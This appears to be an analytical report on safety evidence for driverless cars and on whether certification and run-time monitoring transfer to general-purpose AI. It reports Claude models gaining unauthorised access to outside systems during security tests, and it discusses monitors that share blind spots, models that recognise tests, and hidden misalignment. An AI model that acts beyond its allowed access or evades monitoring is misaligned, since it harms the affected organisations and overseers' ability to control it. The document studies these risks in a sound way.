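In the same month, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars had been involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

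Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. If comparable drivers would have had three injury crashes per million miles, or 810 over the whole distance, a reduction of 82 per cent leaves about 146. Random variation in a count of that size is about 24 either way, so the true reduction would be between 79 and 85 per cent. The main uncertainty is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. Analysts have to match the roads, cities and times of day, and estimate how many minor human crashes go unreported. Errors in these steps could shift the figure, but they would have to be very large to remove the whole advantage.

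The freeway ban is consistent with the crash rate. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added to its count of injury crashes. Roadworks also make up very little of the distance driven. If one mile in 10,000 runs through them, 270 million miles include only 27,000 miles of roadworks, and the overall crash rate would hardly change even if the cars drove badly on all of them.

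### What mileage can prove about deaths

Deaths are far rarer than injuries, so their rate takes much longer to measure. The 3/n bound for tests without a failure still applies, where n is the number of miles instead of tests.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

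A single death makes the task longer, because the estimate has to allow for it.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show parity with human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A safe car can easily fail the shortest version of the test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe as the average driver would be expected to have 1.5 deaths over that distance, and has only a 22 per cent chance of having none. Somebody also has to decide whether to count a death when a speeding driver hits a stopped robotaxi. Waymo's mileage is therefore only now becoming large enough to support a claim about deaths, although it is easily large enough to support the claim about injuries.

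The Dutch figures cover much less driving. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD available, without what RDW calls "any relevant incidents". Even at the American death rate, ordinary drivers would cover that distance without a death about 85 per cent of the time. The 1.8 million kilometres used for the approval provide almost no evidence about the death rate.

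For lesser incidents, the 24 million kilometres support an upper bound of about one per 8 million kilometres, if every relevant incident reached RDW. That bound applies to the car and driver together, so the crash record alone cannot be used to distinguish a good planner from a poor one with alert drivers. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, the planner could be making one every 80,000 kilometres, or one every 8,000 if they catch 999 of every 1,000. For many owners, 8,000 kilometres is less than a year's driving.

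### Why one in a billion hours is out of reach

Showing that cars meet aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, would require three billion hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars driving nonstop would need 342 years to accumulate those hours. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's 270 million miles represent 13.5 million hours, less than half a per cent of the hours required.

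A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, could finish the test faster, in a little over eight years. But by then the public would already have been exposed to all the risk that the test was meant to rule out, and the manufacturer would have had to go the whole time without changing the software.

Simulators can run many more hours than road tests, but they have to reproduce rare dangers at the right frequency, and nobody can check that without the hours of real driving. Engineers also can't calculate a learned planner's failure rate from the failure rates of independent parts, as they do for aircraft, because the planner has no such parts. The safety case must therefore rely on a verified monitor, or on requirements strict enough that an assessor can find the mistakes before the car drives.

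### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car being judged runs the same software as the cars that drove the miles. Developers break that assumption whenever they retrain a learned planner. In April, The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) identified the approved software as version 2026.3.6 and reported that Tesla already planned a much larger model.

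At the rate of the first ten weeks, the Dutch fleet would take about three and a half years to drive 275 million miles. If Tesla replaces the model more often than that, a fleet of that size will never drive enough miles on any single version to show parity on deaths.

Miles driven by an earlier version still provide some evidence about a new one, since the two usually share most of their data and design. There is no accepted method for deciding how much those miles should count. If an assessor halved their value at each retraining, a car that had driven 275 million miles would be credited with about 137 million after one retraining and 69 million after two. Assessors can partly address this problem by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every situation where they choose differently. If the versions differ at one junction in a thousand, people can review those junctions.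 However, the recordings cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's choice.

Waymo's 82 per cent figure has the same limitation, because the company updated its software while the miles accumulated. It is best read as a record of how well Waymo tests and releases its software. That is valuable evidence, arguably more useful to a regulator than a result for one version no longer in use. But a good process can still release a bad version, as the recall and the freeway ban suggest.

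Approval before each significant change is the stricter safeguard. RDW assessed the lower speed margin and the new warnings before Tesla introduced them, and it could describe each change in a sentence. A retrained network is harder to assess this way, because the developer may not know everything that has changed. In the United States, Tesla and Waymo can update their cars without prior approval and answer regulators' questions afterward. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for every modification related to the violations and Tesla's assessment of its effect, and asks whether the company intends to file a recall.

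### Who notices a bad choice?

In-service reporting is supposed to catch problems that approval misses. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly for now, and France has asked for closer monitoring on its roads and prompt attention to drivers' feedback.

How much these records show depends on what people report. In January 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to respond, saying that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many unrelated items. According to NHTSA, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand. At least part of the count therefore depends on someone having described a violation in words. Sixty-two complaints from 2.9 million cars could mean that violations are very rare or that people very rarely report them.

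Outsiders see even less. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the crashes from federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA about "dangerous gaps" in the data the agency collects on automated driving.

Good outcomes rule out some objectives. A planner that optimised only for speed could hardly have produced Waymo's injury rate, unless the safety layer was correcting it constantly. But good outcomes are much less useful for distinguishing between objectives that are all fairly safe. Suppose a fleet meets an empty stop line every ten miles, and one roll in ten million injures somebody. Over 270 million miles, the planner that ignores the stop line and rolls through 73 per cent of empty junctions would cause about two injuries this way, and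 the one that obeys the line and rolls through 2 per cent would probably cause none. That difference would be too small to detect in a total of about 146 injuries, which varies by 24 through chance alone. By contrast, an examiner who took the first planner past ten empty stop lines would expect it to roll through about seven.

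## Do these methods carry over to general-purpose AI models?

Engineers can bound what a general-purpose model does to equipment, files and accounts much as they bound a planner's actions, but they cannot bound most of what a chatbot tells people, because nobody can list the situations in which people will use it or measure most of the harm its answers could do.

General-purpose models are the most widespread use of inferred objectives. Developers train a network to predict text that people wrote, then refine it, partly with a reward function fitted to human judgements of which answer is better. This reward function has the same ambiguities as one inferred for a driving planner. Benchmark scores for such functions only loosely predict how a model trained with them will behave.

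### Five conditions for a workable certificate

Certification and run-time assurance work best under five conditions, which many aircraft and car components meet at least roughly. The other three systems in the table could all contain the same language model, but they differ in what their developers have connected it to.

| Condition | Aircraft or car component | Chatbot | Coding agent | Agent operating physical equipment |
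|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded operational design domain (ODD) | Yes, as declared parameters | No, people can ask anything | Partly, through limits on files, tools and network | Mostly for the surroundings, less so for the instructions |
| Hazards that engineers can list | Mostly | Only in broad categories | Partly | Mostly for motion, less so for purpose |
| Measurable safety properties | Often | Rarely | For its actions, seldom for what its code will do later | Often |
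| A safe fallback state | Usually | Usually, by refusing | Until it does something irreversible | Depends on the machine |
| A monitor whose independence engineers can show | Achievable | Seldom | For permissions, seldom for judging code | Achievable for physical limits |

The chatbot does worst because the effects of its answers depend on who reads them. The same instructions for opening a lock help a burglar as much as someone locked out of their own house, so no measurement of the text alone can separate the safe case from the dangerous one. Refusing is a safe fallback in most conversations, but not when someone needs first-aid instructions immediately.

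A coding agent writes and runs software, so engineers can restrict which files it may change and which networks it may reach, but these restrictions have to work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The declared operating conditions were false, and nothing stopped the tests when those conditions were breached. Ordinary software can test for a network connection, so this condition was easy to check by the standards of the field.

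For a coding agent, the rough equivalent of the recoverable set is the set of states from which engineers can restore everything from a snapshot. A deleted file is recoverable if there is a backup, but a customer database sent to a stranger is not. If the agent took one action a second and a reviewer checked its log every ten minutes, the simplex proof would require that none of the 600 actions between checks could do anything irreversible. Engineers can meet this requirement either by removing the agent's ability to take irreversible actions or by checking each one before it happens.

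The earlier results apply almost unchanged to the motion of physical equipment. Suppose a kitchen robot takes spoken orders through a language model. Its arm moves at up to 1 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds to stop, and a person may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. Ignoring the time between checks, a monitor that stops the arm whenever someone comes within 0.78 metres will bring it to rest before they meet, whatever the language model commanded. But if the model confuses two bottles and has the arm pour bleach into the soup, the monitor may not intervene, because the arm can pour slowly and gently without coming near anyone. An engineer could add a rule about bleach, but it wouldn't cover the many other ways to poison people in a kitchen.

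It is hard to show that a monitor is independent when it has to understand meaning, because the obvious tool is another language model. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but one Claude model was checking the records of others and may miss the same things they do. A taxiing aircraft can fall back on GPS when its camera fails, but there is no comparable independent sensor for whether a paragraph is harmful. Recent evidence also suggests that more capable models are harder to monitor.

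### Written rules around an agent

The most direct adaptation of run-time assurance is a set of rules that ordinary software enforces while the agent works. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, require the user to confirm.

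In tests, rules of this kind prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents. They also eliminated every hazardous action in a set of household-robot tasks and made simulated self-driving cars obey the tested traffic laws in every case. The checks added only milliseconds. As in the table, the results were best where the hazard was physical and easy to state.

Stopping ninety per cent of unsafe actions is useful, but certification would require far more. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in a thousand is unsafe. Rules that stop nine in ten unsafe actions would still let one through every day, on average.

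A rule can also be enforced correctly and still fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent. If payments above $1,000 need confirmation, an agent can make ten payments of $900 without any. The engineer needs to add a running total and decide whether it covers a day or a month, and one account or several. A monitor for a car must also look ahead, but a car's future positions follow from physics, and there is no comparable formula for everything an agent could do with a bank account.

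Someone also has to write all these rules. *AgentSpec* tested rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. For the household robots, about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. In driving, they prevented lawbreaking in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but an engineer would still have to review the rules, for the same reason that inferred constraints are better treated as proposals than as limits.

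### Language models inside a simplex hierarchy

Other proposals give the language model a smaller role. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, MSBAI, that applies the simplex pattern to a hierarchy of agents. Learned agents plan and propose actions. A rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics solver or similar algorithm makes the final decision. Language models translate people's requests into a structured form and help them review evidence, but make no consequential decisions.

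The rules engine can veto an action whatever its benefits, whereas in a reward function enough saved time can outweigh rolling over a stop line. Grosvenor and colleagues also design their checks to differ from the proposing agents in function and implementation. A second language model used as a checker often shares the first one's training lineage.

GURU's published results mostly concern how well it completes tasks. In simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the system raised the share of runs that reached a stable solution from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent across 100 cases. The symbolic layer accounted for 13 percentage points on a measure of how well the simulations captured the air next to the aircraft's surface. These are good engineering results, but they do not show how often the rules engine lets a dangerous action through. Grosvenor and colleagues also overstate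 the regulatory position when they write that guidance in nuclear power, aviation and national security "now requires this pattern". Their sources include a proposed rule, concept papers and an unfinished standard, and they accept that these do not form a single certification regime.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for a similar design in vehicles and robots. The large model helps build an explicit description of the surroundings, such as a map of objects and their relations, and other software reasons about that description. When the model detects a pedestrian, its output should also include the evidence, the uncertainty and the conditions in which the detection is reliable. At run time, the design works as an ordinary simplex system.

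This gives assessors something they can read and test. Its weak point is the step from camera input to description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors there carry through to later checks. They want engineers to treat the description as a boundary that needs safeguards, and to include an explicit "unknown" where the model cannot tell.

### Safety case, proof or narrow certificate?

There is good reason to adapt safety cases from aviation and other industries to general-purpose AI models, because such a model, like an automated car, has no fixed test to pass. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that the developer of an advanced AI system could make: the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

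Anthropic has tried writing something close to this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety policy.

The main objection is that the evidence is too immature to support the argument built on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She values outside evaluators but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and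 "auditing". This is a strong reason not to treat such a safety case as a certificate, but a weaker reason not to write one, because a written argument lets outsiders find any step that lacks evidence.

The "guaranteed safe AI" programme aims for much more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The braking car is a simple example. Its world model is the equation for stopping distance, its specification is that the car must not touch the obstacle, and anyone can verify the result with a calculator.

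The programme is appealing because its guarantee, like the simplex proof, does not depend on trusting the AI system. Even a model that is hard to understand could search for the proof, since a small program can check it afterwards. The verifier is therefore the most attainable part of the programme.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the other two parts, a world model and a specification, outside narrow settings. A world model for a chatbot would have to predict what readers do with its answers. Zheng and colleagues note that even for robots, the link between physical observations and symbolic concepts is often incomplete in open surroundings, and that better perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty. The specification is even harder to supply, because developers collected human preferences where they could not write one. If they infer the specification from people, the proof will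 show only that the system meets an estimate of what those people want.

Supporters can answer that a rough world model may still be useful if it errs on the side of caution, and that a specification may cover only the worst outcomes. Both answers are reasonable, but they reduce what can be guaranteed. A rule like "Never send data outside this network" is specific enough to use in a proof, but "Never help anyone do serious harm" is not, and the second rule matters at least as much for a general-purpose model.

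A third group holds that certification suits only narrow systems. Grosvenor and colleagues think language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, and they build their system from many specialised models. EASA's guidance also excludes artificial general intelligence. A certificate covers a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no stated use to certify.

This view is right about the model by itself, but a system that contains the model could still be certified. The kitchen robot's manufacturer could certify that the robot's arm will stop before it reaches a person, without making any claim about the cooking. The certificate would be valid, but only for a small part of what the robot does, and people would have to avoid treating it as approval of the rest.

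### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most developed outside assessments of general-purpose models are currently reviews of what the developers themselves have written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The main ones, slightly shortened, are these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
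- Expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If it exists all the same, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". Unlike aviation's classes of failure condition, these ratings have no assigned probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

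The report's reasoning is hard to assess because its four strands of evidence may not be independent. It bases its claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Each strand alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each cuts the odds to a third. Four independent strands would cut them by a factor of 81, but if a model that could mislead one could mislead them all, the true factor might be close to three. Aircraft engineers face the same problem when redundant channels can fail together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several strands at once.

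In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

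In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from inability and was unconvinced by the arguments from control and good behaviour. An inability argument can be sound. The FAA was willing to consider Collins's cruise-level network partly because a bad suggestion could do little harm. But that network will stay as limited as it was at approval, whereas developers of general-purpose models are working to make each new model more capable, so the argument has to be made again for each one and will eventually fail.

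A second review suggests that this could matter soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk of this kind. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The October reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. Such access exposes reviewers to more confidential material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic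 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### What the review can compel

Unlike a certificate, METR's review has no legal force. METR is not a certification authority, and it had no external requirement to check Anthropic's argument against. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge is not a condition of sale.

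California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks. Neither law requires an authority to find a model safe before it is released.

Anthropic's own policy fills part of the gap, but Anthropic can change it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism that the policy's latest version dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk, and that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility, which an aircraft maker does not have over the failure rates in its certification basis.

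Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. The second point is more serious, because METR's published criticisms show that its staff are willing to disagree with Anthropic, but not that they have any authority over it.

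The Dutch approval of Tesla's system had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. RDW kept most of its evidence secret, while METR published its doubts. But if RDW had found Tesla's evidence "far from adequate", it could have refused approval and kept the system off Dutch roads. METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic could have blocked publication under the October terms.
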